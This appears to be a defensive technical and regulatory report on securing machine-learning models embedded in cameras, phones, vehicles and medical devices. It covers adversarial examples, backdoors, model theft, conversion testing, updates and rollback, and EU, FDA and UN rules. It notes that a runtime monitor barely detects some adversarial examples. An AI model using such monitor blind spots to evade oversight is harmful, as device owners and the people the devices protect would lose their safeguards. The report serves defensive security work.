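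An unpatched device stays secure only until somebody finds one of its flaws and works out how to exploit it. Obscure firmware used to be protected by the effort it took to search for flaws. Suppose a device has five unknown flaws and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one each year. The chance that they find none in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If new tools make searching easier and raise the yearly chance to 10%, the chance that they find none falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty over a long service life.

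Faster searching also helps vendors find and fix flaws, but unsupported devices don't receive the fixes. When another vendor patches a component that these devices share, attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, then exploit it on the unsupported devices.

Even prompt patching is often too late. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reports that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released. That average can include only flaws that attackers did exploit, and they may never exploit most flaws in a camera.

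Turning a flaw into a working attack is still harder than finding it. The security company Finite State used language models to analyse firmware from routers, car control units and industrial controllers. It demonstrated 68 of the 802 suspected flaws that would let an attacker inject commands or code. In another Forescout experiment, AI helped adapt an exploit to industrial controllers, but this took extensive help from researchers and more than $500 in model use, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* quotes the researchers as saying that "substantial barriers remain" for such low-level systems.

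AI is quickly making exploits easier to write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that half of the models Forescout tested in 2026 could write working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 93% failed to develop exploits.

Forescout advises isolating devices that no longer receive patches and making suppliers state how long support will last, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers how long support lasts. Isolation only partly protects a device that contains a model. A camera without a network connection still processes whatever people hold up in front of it, and if someone discovers a pattern that fools it, the maker cannot easily send a better model.

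### Does access to a model make an attack practical?

Huang and colleagues argue that having a model on one's own phone doesn't by itself give an attacker a usable attack on other people's phones. Each kind of attack faces further obstacles. An adversarial example must reach the victim's model, and a backdoor must get into the installed file without visible changes. An attacker who rewrites weights has to find the few that matter among millions. Someone trying to steal a model may face custom encryption and an unfamiliar engine, and an attack on the battery may work on one accelerator but not another.

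Reported success rates often leave out what an attack requires. Huang and colleagues and Tsiatsikas and colleagues both describe an experiment in which researchers added code to Android apps to change pictures before the model received them. This worked on 82% of 320 apps, but a victim would have to install the altered app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that every category of attack includes an attack that is at least 93% effective. Their figures don't support this for attacks on availability, where the largest effect is a 21% battery drain. The other percentages measure different things, such as how many apps an attack affects or how accurately it identifies a model's layers.

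Anyone who buys one unit can practice an attack on it as many times as they like. The team that damaged models in Intel's USB accelerator made thousands of attempts to find its sensitive spots. An attacker could make those attempts at home on their own unit, and the victim would see only the one that works. Ren and colleagues' attack on a smile detector also improved with practice.

Both arguments fit into a simple formula:

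P(success) = P(input reaches the victim's model) × P(input works once it does)

Rehearsal can bring the chance that an input fools the model close to 1, but it doesn't make the input more likely to reach the model. Suppose a rehearsed picture fools a model 95% of the time. If there is a 1% chance that a particular person will open it in the right app, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the attacker can hold the picture up to a doorbell camera, it succeeds 95% of the time. If the attacker sends it to 100,000 phones running the same model, and each owner has the same 1% chance of opening it in the right app, about 950 attacks should succeed.

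Much of the disagreement therefore comes from looking at different products. Huang and colleagues' argument is convincing for most phone apps but much less reassuring for cameras in public places. For cars, the argument from rehearsal is largely untested, because the researchers who put stickers on traffic signs had no access to the models used in production cars.

### What researchers attack and what they defend

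Research on defenses concentrates on a different problem from research on attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues sorted papers from 2019 to 2025 by their main subject:

| Subject | Attack papers | Defense papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | 4 | 27 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 0 |
| Privacy of data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Delays and battery drain | 1 | 0 |

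Model theft is the subject of 24% of the attack papers but 61% of the defense papers. The second figure is rounded down to half in the review's abstract and up to two thirds in its conclusion. Adversarial attacks are the subject of 35% of the attack papers and none of the defense papers.

The total is 61 papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defenses, although the defense categories add up to only 43. The earlier figure of 71, which comes from the review's introduction, is too high, probably because it includes the ten earlier surveys that the review discusses separately.

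Part of the imbalance comes from how the researchers searched. Their query for defenses included terms such as "trusted execution" and "obfuscation" but not "robustness" or "adversarial training", so it could easily have missed a paper about making a small model more robust unless the paper also used a word such as "defense". They also say the FakeNN system protects against both theft and adversarial attacks, but list it only under theft. With just 17 attack papers, moving one to another category changes each category's share by about six percentage points.

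There is probably still a real gap, because a few misplaced papers could not explain the difference between 27 papers and none. Commercial interests may be one reason, since a stolen model costs its maker money, while a misled model mostly harms the person who relies on it. Most of the defenses in the review hide the weights, but an attacker may be able to mislead a model without knowing them, for example by holding a printed pattern in front of a camera.

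## How assurance differs from cloud deployment

Assurance means evidence and argument that a product is acceptably secure and stays so in use. A cloud provider can keep gathering that evidence while the service operates, because the model runs on the provider's own machines. The maker of a camera with an embedded model must gather most of it before the sale. After that, the maker depends on reports from devices that other people own, and on those devices installing its updates.

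| | Cloud model | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | The provider | Everyone who owns the product |
| Who sees the queries | The provider, who can look for attacks but also sees users' data | Usually only the device's owner |
| Limiting access | The provider can require an account and cap the number of queries | The owner can try as many inputs as the hardware can process |
| Withdrawing access | The provider closes an account or switches the model off | The maker can withhold updates and keys but cannot recall a copy |
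| Speed of a fix | The provider replaces the model once | Every device has to download and install the new model |
| Logs | On the provider's servers | On the device, where space is short and the owner may alter them |
| Effect of errors | Usually a wrong answer on a screen | More often a physical movement, such as a closing gate |

The last row has many exceptions. For example, the Gemini assistant that opened a window ran in the cloud, and an app that sorts photographs on a phone doesn't move any physical objects.

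Limiting access to a model can make attacks much slower. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers who offer a model online to protect it against attacks through its online interface, for example by limiting how fast customers can query it. The most successful attack on the smile detector described earlier used 24,000 training pictures. With a cap of 1,000 pictures a day, collecting the model's answers would take 24 days, and the provider might notice. On a phone that processes 30 pictures a second, collecting them would take about 13 minutes. An attacker can get around a cap by opening more accounts, but this leaves traces on the provider's servers.

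Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, states that cloud customers can rely on the provider to establish that the hardware and software are trustworthy, while customers who run models on their own equipment have to check this themselves. This is the view of a vendor that sells cloud services and security software. It also fits a hospital with an IT department better than a family with a doorbell camera, because the family can't do these checks and the maker has to do them instead.

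### What the cloud does worse

A cloud model requires users to send their data to a provider. Even an honest provider may store pictures longer than users expect. A break-in at the provider can expose every customer's data at once, while someone who steals a camera gets the pictures of one household.

The cloud is also a shared point of failure. An outage stops the service for everyone, whereas a local model keeps working without a connection. Cloud updates reach all customers quickly, including bad ones.

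NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, made much the same comparison. It listed better privacy, availability and speed among the advantages of local models, and the extra work of isolating programs and resisting side-channel attacks among the drawbacks. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The report found little research on the newer hardware, so it based its analysis largely on graphics processors and older experience with cloud services.

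They warn that relying on a single vendor creates a single point of failure and that identical systems give attackers one large target. This applies to both embedded and cloud deployment. A million cameras with the same model file all have the weaknesses in that file, even though they don't share a server.

### Products that use both

Many products combine local and cloud models. A doorbell might detect people locally and send only uncertain pictures to a larger model in the cloud. Its maker has to test both models and the rule that chooses between them, because an attacker may be able to influence the choice. Jamming the doorbell's wireless connection forces it to rely on the local model. Inputs that make the local model uncertain cause the doorbell to send pictures to the cloud that would otherwise have stayed in the house.

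Updates also complicate assurance, because the provider can replace the cloud model immediately, while some doorbells will run an old local model for months. If three local versions and two cloud versions are in use, the maker has six combinations to test.

Some systems split a single neural network across several devices. NCC Group recommended this only where privacy and integrity are not critical, or where one party owns all the devices. A device that processes the first or last layers may be able to reconstruct the user's input or the model's output.

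### Testing the model that ships

Makers commonly accept a converted model if its accuracy is close to the original's. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) shows how much this check can miss. Rane converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with the standard procedures of four widely used tools, then compared every decision the converted models made with the original model's.

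The ordinary floating-point conversions changed no decisions. Many of the 8-bit conversions of the two smaller image models lost so much accuracy that any test would catch the loss. The four 8-bit image models that kept their accuracy were more worrying, because they still changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions.

One 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-50 changed about 320 of the original's decisions on 7,854 pictures, but its accuracy was only 0.15 percentage points lower because it corrected 102 mistakes and made 114 new ones. The remaining changes, roughly 100, replaced one wrong answer with another. Most of the changes affected pictures for which the original's top probabilities were close. In one typical case, the original gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and a converted model reversed the order.

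Rane therefore proposes a small test set of the 200 pictures with the smallest gap between the original model's first and second choices. It detected all 40 converted image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and raised no false alarms on exact copies. However, a rule that rejects a model for a single changed decision would reject almost every 8-bit model. A maker would do better to count the changes, or to compare each new build with the last approved one. Like other sets of normal pictures, this one does not test for backdoors.

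Rane ran the phone software on ordinary computer processors, so these experiments don't measure differences between chips. Shin (2026) tested for those differences in *Is INT8 Portable?* by running the same 8-bit file on different hardware. Two chips gave identical answers for all 1,000 test pictures when they used the same routines for integer arithmetic, but agreed on only 958 to 965 when the routines differed. The floating-point version gave the same answers everywhere Shin measured it, although *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, reports slight differences in raw floating-point outputs between some inference engines.

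Larger failures can also go unnoticed. A Qualcomm accelerator ignored the quantization scales in Shin's file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, but the model still compiled and ran without an error message. A DEEPX accelerator rejected the same type of file, which is inconvenient but much safer. Speed also depends on the chip. The 8-bit model ran 2.1 times as fast as the floating-point model on one processor, but took 1.8 times as long on another that lacked a suitable instruction. Shin tested only one unit of each device, but a single such result is enough to show a maker that its own product is affected.

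These differences complicate the use of two accelerators to detect faults. If the two chips use different integer routines, they may disagree on about 4% of inputs even when both are working properly. A camera that processes 30 pictures a second could then raise more than one false alarm every second. Using two chips of the same type avoids this, but both then share any design flaw.

The test should also cover the rest of the product. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on deploying models to Qualcomm hardware, notes that conversion tools may rearrange the data and break the code that prepares inputs or reads outputs. Testing the model file alone would not reveal this. The maker should feed pictures through the real sensor and check what the finished device does.

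Hostile tests should use the finished device for the same reason, and testers should choose them based on who can reach the product. A camera on a public street needs tests with printed patterns at realistic distances and in different light. An unattended industrial controller may need fault injection and side-channel measurements, which would be excessive for a photo app. The app needs tests with malicious model files and with other apps that try to misuse the accelerator.

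The maker needs 59 failed trials in a row to be 95% confident that a pattern's success rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Even then, the result applies only to the pattern tested.

### Signed files and bills of materials

When the product ships, the maker should sign the model and supply a bill of materials, a list of the components inside. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published minimum contents for such lists when a product contains AI. They are voluntary, and they add to the ordinary list of software components. For a camera, the most useful entries would be these:

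| Part | What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, the model it derives from, and a hash of the file | Whether a flaw in a public model affects this camera |
| Data | Source, processing steps and a hash of each dataset | Whether the model learned from data that later turned out to contain a backdoor |
| Inference engine and firmware | Names and versions of libraries and runtime software | Whether a newly published flaw affects this camera |
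| Hardware | A link to the list of hardware components | Whether the camera contains a vulnerable chip |

A hash identifies one exact file. If the maker converts the same model for two chips, the list needs a hash for each converted file, because the hash of the original matches neither. Recording the conversion tool and the calibration images would also make sense. Rane made two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 with the same tool and settings but different calibration images, and the two versions' decisions differed in 3.4% of cases.

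Bills of materials would have helped with the flaws in FatFs, the memory-card library, because a maker with complete lists could have searched them for the library's name instead of examining every product. A list can't fix anything by itself, and the G7 group says it has to feed into tools that track vulnerabilities. It may also have gaps, since whoever writes the list has to enter the model file's hash as unknown if the supplier doesn't provide the file.

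Cloud services also need a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) covers AI software and software that runs as an online service. A cloud provider can update its list when it updates its servers, but a camera maker needs a separate list for every version still in use.

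### Updating a million cameras

A cloud provider replaces its model once, and nobody can query the old version any more. A device maker has to get the new model onto every device. Suppose a maker has sold a million cameras and releases a model that fixes a serious weakness. If 95% of the cameras install it within 90 days, which would be a good result, 50,000 are still exposed.

The cameras are also exposed during those 90 days. If the same fraction of the remaining cameras updates every day, the number still exposed after t days is

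1,000,000 × 0.05^(t/90)

This gives about 792,000 cameras after a week and 368,000 after a month. The formula probably gives too low a number after day 90, because the remaining cameras are likely to be those that have lost their connection or whose owners have switched off updates.

Real fleets can update much more slowly. *CROSSCON* (2024), a paper on security for connected devices, cites an analysis of 1,061,284 devices whose firmware was 19.2 months old on average. That analysis predates 2024 and covers connected devices in general, so it does not show how quickly owners of smart cameras update today.

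Counting the remaining devices is difficult. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models locally. For each of five security fixes, it classified network addresses as still below the fixed version, fixed, or no longer present. A camera maker should also count missing devices separately, because a camera that has stopped reporting may be in a landfill, or it may be working offline and still be vulnerable.

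Makers usually release an update in stages, because a faulty one could disable the whole fleet. Sending it to 1% of the cameras first limits a failure to 10,000 devices, but it leaves the other 990,000 exposed for longer. ETSI also requires developers to plan for cases where they can't provide an update. For example, a camera maker might tell owners to disconnect the camera from the gate, or it might switch off the affected feature remotely if the camera is still online.

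### Preventing a return to old models

An attacker can undo a fix by reinstalling an old model. Suppose version 7 fails to detect people wearing a certain printed shirt, and version 8 corrects this. Version 7 still has the maker's valid signature, so a device that checks only signatures will accept it.

Rollback protection adds a counter c, stored in hardware that allows it to rise but never to fall. The device reads the version number v from the signed file and accepts the model only if

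the signature is valid and v ≥ c

After installing version 8, the device sets c to 8 and rejects version 7 from then on.

If the device raises the counter before checking that the new model works, a faulty update leaves it with a new model that doesn't work and an old one it won't accept. It is safer to install version 8 beside version 7, test it on a few pictures with known answers, and only then raise the counter. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. If version 8 proves faulty after the counter has been raised, the maker can sign version 7's weights again as version 9, although this also brings back the old weakness.

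Not every device has this protection. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) collected information on 200 connected devices and concluded that open-source firmware often lacks both rollback protection and automatic updates. Commercial firmware was more secure but gave owners less freedom to change their devices. Rollback protection is part of the reason, because it also stops owners from reinstalling an older version they prefer.

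A new model needs new tests even if the change seems small, because retraining also affects its decisions on other pictures. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model, with a fresh security evaluation. Rane's results suggest that smaller updates need some of this testing too. Converting the same weights again with different calibration pictures also changes decisions, so every build needs at least a comparison with the previous one. The full set of physical tests can wait for larger changes.

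### Monitoring devices that go offline

Once the cameras are deployed, the maker can use attestation to find out which software and model each one loaded, but not whether it still gives sensible answers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that devices also report the condition of their sensors and statistics about their inferences, such as how many they run, how confident the answers are and how long they take. A sudden rise in processing time might indicate an attack that floods the detector with false objects. A fall in confidence might mean that somebody has altered the model, or just that the lens is dirty.

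The device has to store these reports while it is offline and send them later. Recording 100 bytes for every picture at 30 pictures a second would produce about 259 MB a day. A 200-byte summary every minute would take up less than 0.3 MB a day, or about 2 MB for a week offline, but a two-second attack may not show up in a one-minute average. A camera could keep full records for a short time and save them permanently only when something unusual happens.

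Signing and numbering the reports lets the maker detect altered or missing ones. If reports 501 to 540 never arrive, the maker at least knows that the camera recorded something during that time. Reports should contain as little personal data as possible. A camera that uploads every doubtful picture for analysis gives up much of the privacy that local processing was meant to provide.

Monitoring mostly protects honest owners, because somebody who wants to practice an attack can disconnect their own camera from the network.

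Microsoft suggests giving a device its keys and other sensitive data on a renewable lease. To renew the lease, the device has to prove again that it is running approved software. Microsoft also wants evidence of where the model came from, because an approved system can load a harmful model.

The length of the lease is a compromise. A seven-day lease lets a stolen camera with no connection keep running its model for up to a week, but with a one-hour lease, a short network failure could switch off every camera in a factory. An expired lease also doesn't protect weights that an attacker has already copied from memory. Microsoft acknowledges that disconnected devices can't rely on live revocation, and recommends postponing risky operations when a device lacks acceptable evidence. A device can wait to release a password, but postponement doesn't work for urgent operations such as braking a car.

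### What a runtime monitor can detect

A monitor on the device can react without a connection. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) presents one that checks eight numbers for each inference. Two describe the input picture, three describe values inside the model, and three describe how confident the answer is. The monitor learns the normal range of each number for each class from clean pictures. It flags an inference if any number is outside its range for the class the model chose.

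They tested it on a small network that classifies photos into ten classes, with 32-bit floating-point weights:

| What the monitor had to judge | Share of inferences flagged |
|---|---|
| Intact model, normal pictures | 1.0% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy practically unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy down by 50 to 74 percentage points | 66.5–100% |
| Pictures of house numbers, which the model was not trained on | 13.6% |
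| Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent | 16.1% |
| Adversarial examples, fast gradient sign method | 1.3% |

The monitor detects badly damaged models well, because damaged floating-point weights tend to produce enormous values inside the network. It is nearly useless against single adversarial examples, even though the attacker in these tests did not try to avoid it. It flagged successful attacks using the fast gradient sign method hardly more often than it flagged normal pictures.

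The good result may not hold for many embedded models. When the researchers used 8-bit integer weights, even 500 random bit flips hardly affected accuracy, so they had too few damaged models to test. Breier and colleagues found that electromagnetic pulses can still ruin 8-bit models, but nobody has tried this monitor on that kind of damage.

False alarms are a bigger problem than a rate of 1% suggests. To reduce them, the monitor raises an alarm only if it flags at least two of the last three inferences. If p is the chance of a flag, the chance of an alarm is

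3p²(1 − p) + p³

A healthy model with p = 0.0103 has a probability of about 0.00032 of meeting the alarm condition at each inference. A camera that processes 30 pictures a second makes about 2.6 million inferences a day, so it would meet the condition more than 800 times a day. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags out of six would reduce this to one false alarm in 9.2 million inferences. Each camera would then raise a false alarm about every three and a half days, and a fleet of a million would raise about 280,000 a day. The calculation also treats inferences as independent, but consecutive video frames are similar, so one difficult scene could set off many flags in a row.

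Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Reloading the model from a protected copy takes little effort and would repair damage from a fault, so a camera could do it every few days without disturbing its users. Sending a technician after each alarm would be impractical.

### Fail-safes outside the model

Since tests and monitors will miss some failures, the product should stay safe when the model is wrong. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests starting with one real device and asking four questions about it. Take a camera that controls a motorised gate and is supposed to keep it from closing on people:

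1. *What decisions does the device make autonomously?* It decides when the gate may close.
2. *What inputs influence those decisions?* The picture does, and so do the confidence threshold, the model file and any commands from the network. A passer-by can influence the picture, and someone with access to the settings can change the threshold.
3. *What happens if the device fails or is compromised?* The gate could close on a person, or open for a burglar.
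4. *What fallback exists if the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted?* If the answer is "none", the gate needs another safeguard before anyone improves the model.

A suitable safeguard would be a pressure-sensitive strip on the edge of the gate that cuts power to the motor when it touches something. It should be wired directly to the motor, because a strip that sends its signal through the camera's software fails whenever that software does. The Canadian guidance also calls for a regularly tested shutdown control that people can reach and that does not depend on the AI.

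Whether safeguards fail independently matters more than how many there are. If the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the strip fails one time in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both will fail about once in a million times. A second camera with the same model offers much less protection, because a shirt that hides its wearer from one camera will probably hide them from the other.

Choosing the safe state can be hard. An open gate protects people from injury but lets burglars in, and an attacker might cover the camera to make the gate open. The maker could have the gate stop where it is and call a guard, with a manual release for emergencies. No single default suits every product. A drone, for example, can't switch off its motors in flight.

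Software can limit the model's decisions too. Microsoft recommends a separate program with fixed rules that decides which of the model's proposed actions to carry out, and how often. For the gate, a rule might forbid more than one opening every ten seconds. Such a rule would still allow a wrong opening within that limit, so Microsoft also recommends independent approval or a physical safeguard for actions with serious consequences.

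### Retiring a device

Destroying a retired camera's encryption keys makes every copy of its data unreadable at once, whereas overwriting the data takes time and may miss copies in parts of the storage that software can't reach. Destroying the keys only works if the camera has encrypted everything from the start and no other copy of the keys exists. Nobody can add this feature when the camera is retired, so the buyer has to ask for it when choosing the product.

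The maker also has to cancel the stolen camera's access to its servers. This requires a separate identity for each device, which the Canadian guidance recommends. If a million cameras share one password, cancelling it disconnects all of them.

The guidance recommends remotely erasing lost and stolen devices and immediately cancelling their access. Remote erasure fails if the thief never reconnects the camera, but cancellation still works because it takes effect on the maker's servers. Neither measure can recover a model that somebody has already copied. A cloud provider can delete a retired model from its own machines, but its customers have to trust it to delete their data as well.

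## Laws and standards for products with machine learning

The Canadian guidance on edge AI is only advice, but the European Union is making many of the same practices compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products in general. Its AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. In December 2026, most of these duties still lie ahead:

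| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report attacks that exploit their products |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for high-risk uses, such as identifying people at a distance or running critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers' remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

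### Secure design and updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, even indirectly. It also covers the maker's own cloud services if the product needs them for one of its functions. For example, if a doorbell's built-in model can't classify a picture confidently and the doorbell sends it to a larger model that the maker runs in the cloud, the maker has to secure both models. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* lists the exceptions, which include medical devices and motor vehicles.

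From December 2027, a maker has to assess a product's security risks and design the product accordingly. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It also needs secure default settings, access controls, protection against unauthorized changes to data and programs, and a way to receive security updates. The risk assessment determines which of these requirements apply, and the maker has to justify leaving any out.

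Makers remain responsible for parts they get from others, including free software. A maker that finds a flaw in such a part must report it to the part's maintainer and fix it in its own product. The maintainer of FatFs, the memory-card library, did not respond, but each camera maker would still have had to repair its own copy.

This duty lasts for at least five years, or longer if people can be expected to use the product for longer. For example, a camera that normally lasts eight years needs more than five years of patches. The period can be shorter than five years only if the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Companies that break the main rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

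These rules don't help much with devices already in use. For products sold before 11 December 2027, the maker's only duty is to report attacks, unless someone substantially modifies the product later. The maker of a camera sold in 2026 may therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are exploiting it, but have no duty under this law to fix it.

### Reporting attacks within a day

Makers send their reports through a single website, which opened on the day the duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each report goes to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

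If a maker learns at 9:00 on 1 March that attackers are using a flaw in its camera, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on 2 March and a fuller notification by 9:00 on 4 March. If it releases a fix on 20 March, the final report is due by 3 April. It must also inform the affected users. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as a break-in at the server that distributes updates.

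The duty covers a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. This excludes most of the attacks described so far. Researchers who mislead a camera in their laboratory do not trigger the duty, nor does a buyer who copies the model from their own camera, because in both cases the owner has given permission.

An attack in which a burglar wears a printed shirt to hide from a camera is harder to classify. The law defines a vulnerability broadly enough that it might include the model's weakness. But according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the 24-hour reporting period begins only when the maker is reasonably certain that an attack has happened. A maker will seldom be certain that the camera missed a person because of an attack and not an ordinary mistake. The reports will probably be useful for counting attacks on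 device drivers and network software, but much less useful for counting attacks on models.

### The AI Act's list of attacks on models

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks to guard against. The binding requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also cover data confidentiality, but they don't name the other three attacks.

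Still, the article requires such measures only "where appropriate" and sets no pass mark, so a manufacturer cannot tell from it whether a camera that misses 5% of people in patterned shirts is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and natural changes such as bad weather, while the article uses it for resistance to errors and faults and treats resistance to attackers as cybersecurity.

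A product can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk product that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker's declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for meeting the rules, must show that the product has the protection Article 15 requires. The maker needs separate evidence that the product meets the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

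This saves the maker a second security assessment, but the outcome then depends on how assessors read the general requirements. An introductory passage of the Cyber Resilience Act says the risk assessment of a high-risk system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Such passages guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves. The Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws interact, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

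Technical standards could define what "appropriate" means, but they are late. This delay is a main reason why the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties had been due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products.

The amendment also clarifies an exemption for existing designs. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the system's machine learning model is a significant change. If it is, a maker could lose the exemption by retraining a weak model to make it harder to fool, and would therefore have a reason not to retrain it.

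### One camera under the EU rules

A wireless home security camera that detects people and goes on sale in January 2028 will need a stricter assessment because the Cyber Resilience Act classes home security cameras as "important" products. The maker can do this assessment itself only if it fully applies recognised European standards or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise an independent body has to examine the camera.

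The maker's file has to contain:

- the risk assessment, including how and where people will use the camera
- a description of the design and of how the software parts work together
- a software bill of materials
- the results of security tests
- the procedure for receiving reports of flaws and distributing fixes
- the reasons for the chosen support period.

The maker must keep this file for at least ten years. The description of where people will use the camera matters for the model because a camera that faces a street processes pictures of strangers. A risk assessment for such a camera would be hard to justify if it ignored what a stranger could wear or hold up. But the law does not require a test with printed patterns, and a maker could decide that the risk is small.

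After the sale, the camera has to install security updates automatically unless its owner switches this off. The maker must provide them free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. This separation works less well for a model than for a driver. A programmer can fix a driver by adding one missing length check, but retraining a model also changes its other decisions, so the owner can't get the fix alone.

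An update can also make the camera a different product in law if it is a substantial modification, meaning that it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. Adding face recognition would probably count as substantial, while retraining the detector to resist the shirt probably would not.

Whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a camera depends on its purpose. A camera that only starts a recording when it detects a person would normally fall outside them. A camera that identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database is likely to fall under the duties that start on 2 December 2027.

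Some cameras keep motorised gates from closing on people. Under the Digital Omnibus, such a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the maker advertises it as a convenience. A safety component is high-risk if the product it belongs to also needs an independent assessment because of such dangers. But the gate would normally count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

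Wireless cameras sold before December 2027 are still subject to some regulation. CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* reports that an older set of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment remains in place until the Cyber Resilience Act takes over.

### Medical devices and planned model changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and since March 2023 the law has made cybersecurity part of that review. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, along with a list of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. It must also provide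 patches on a regular schedule, and faster for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

These requirements apply to software in general. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also names data poisoning, model evasion (misleading a model with altered inputs) and model theft as threats that makers should consider. Draft guidance is not binding, but it indicates what reviewers may ask about.

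The FDA generally does not require a new review for a change that only strengthens a medical device's cybersecurity. Retraining a model to resist an attack does not fit this category well, because it can also change the model's diagnoses when there is no attack.

Once the FDA has authorized a predetermined change control plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without a new submission each time. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

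For example, the maker of an app that checks skin lesions might plan to retrain it on new photographs and release a version only if it still finds at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed test set. Extending the app to a different disease would need a new review. The protocol should include testing the converted model on the device itself, since conversion alone can change several per cent of a model's decisions. The plan could also include retraining against newly discovered adversarial examples, which would shorten the time patients rely on a model with a known weakness.

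In Europe, medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, so manufacturers of two similar products can have different duties. The Act covers a fitness watch that monitors the heart but isn't a medical device, and classes it as an important product. A medical heart monitor with the same sensor is covered by medical-device law and, if its AI is high-risk, by the AI Act from August 2028.

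### Vehicles

Vehicle rules cover the manufacturer's processes as well as the vehicle. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks from development through post-production. An authority certifies this system for up to three years. The manufacturer also needs approval for each vehicle type, which requires a risk assessment and tests of the protections. It must then monitor its vehicles for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year.

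UN Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. The maker must protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses, and check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority has approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or to a safe state. In the EU, both regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the UN agreement behind the regulations.

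The rules on updates suit machine learning models fairly well. The maker may need the authority's agreement before releasing a new pedestrian detector for emergency braking, because it could affect an approved function, but would not need it for a new speech model for the radio. Returning to a previous version has to work alongside rollback protection, as on a camera.

Regulation 155 gives less direction about misleading inputs. It was written to address threats to a vehicle's electronics, such as tampered updates and hostile messages, and it has no specific test for machine-learning models. Stickers that make a car miss a stop sign do not alter its software. A manufacturer can include them in its risk assessment, but the regulation sets no limit on how many signs a car may miss.

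Most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly to vehicles. According to the Digital Omnibus, the EU's vehicle rules are to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but it sets no date.

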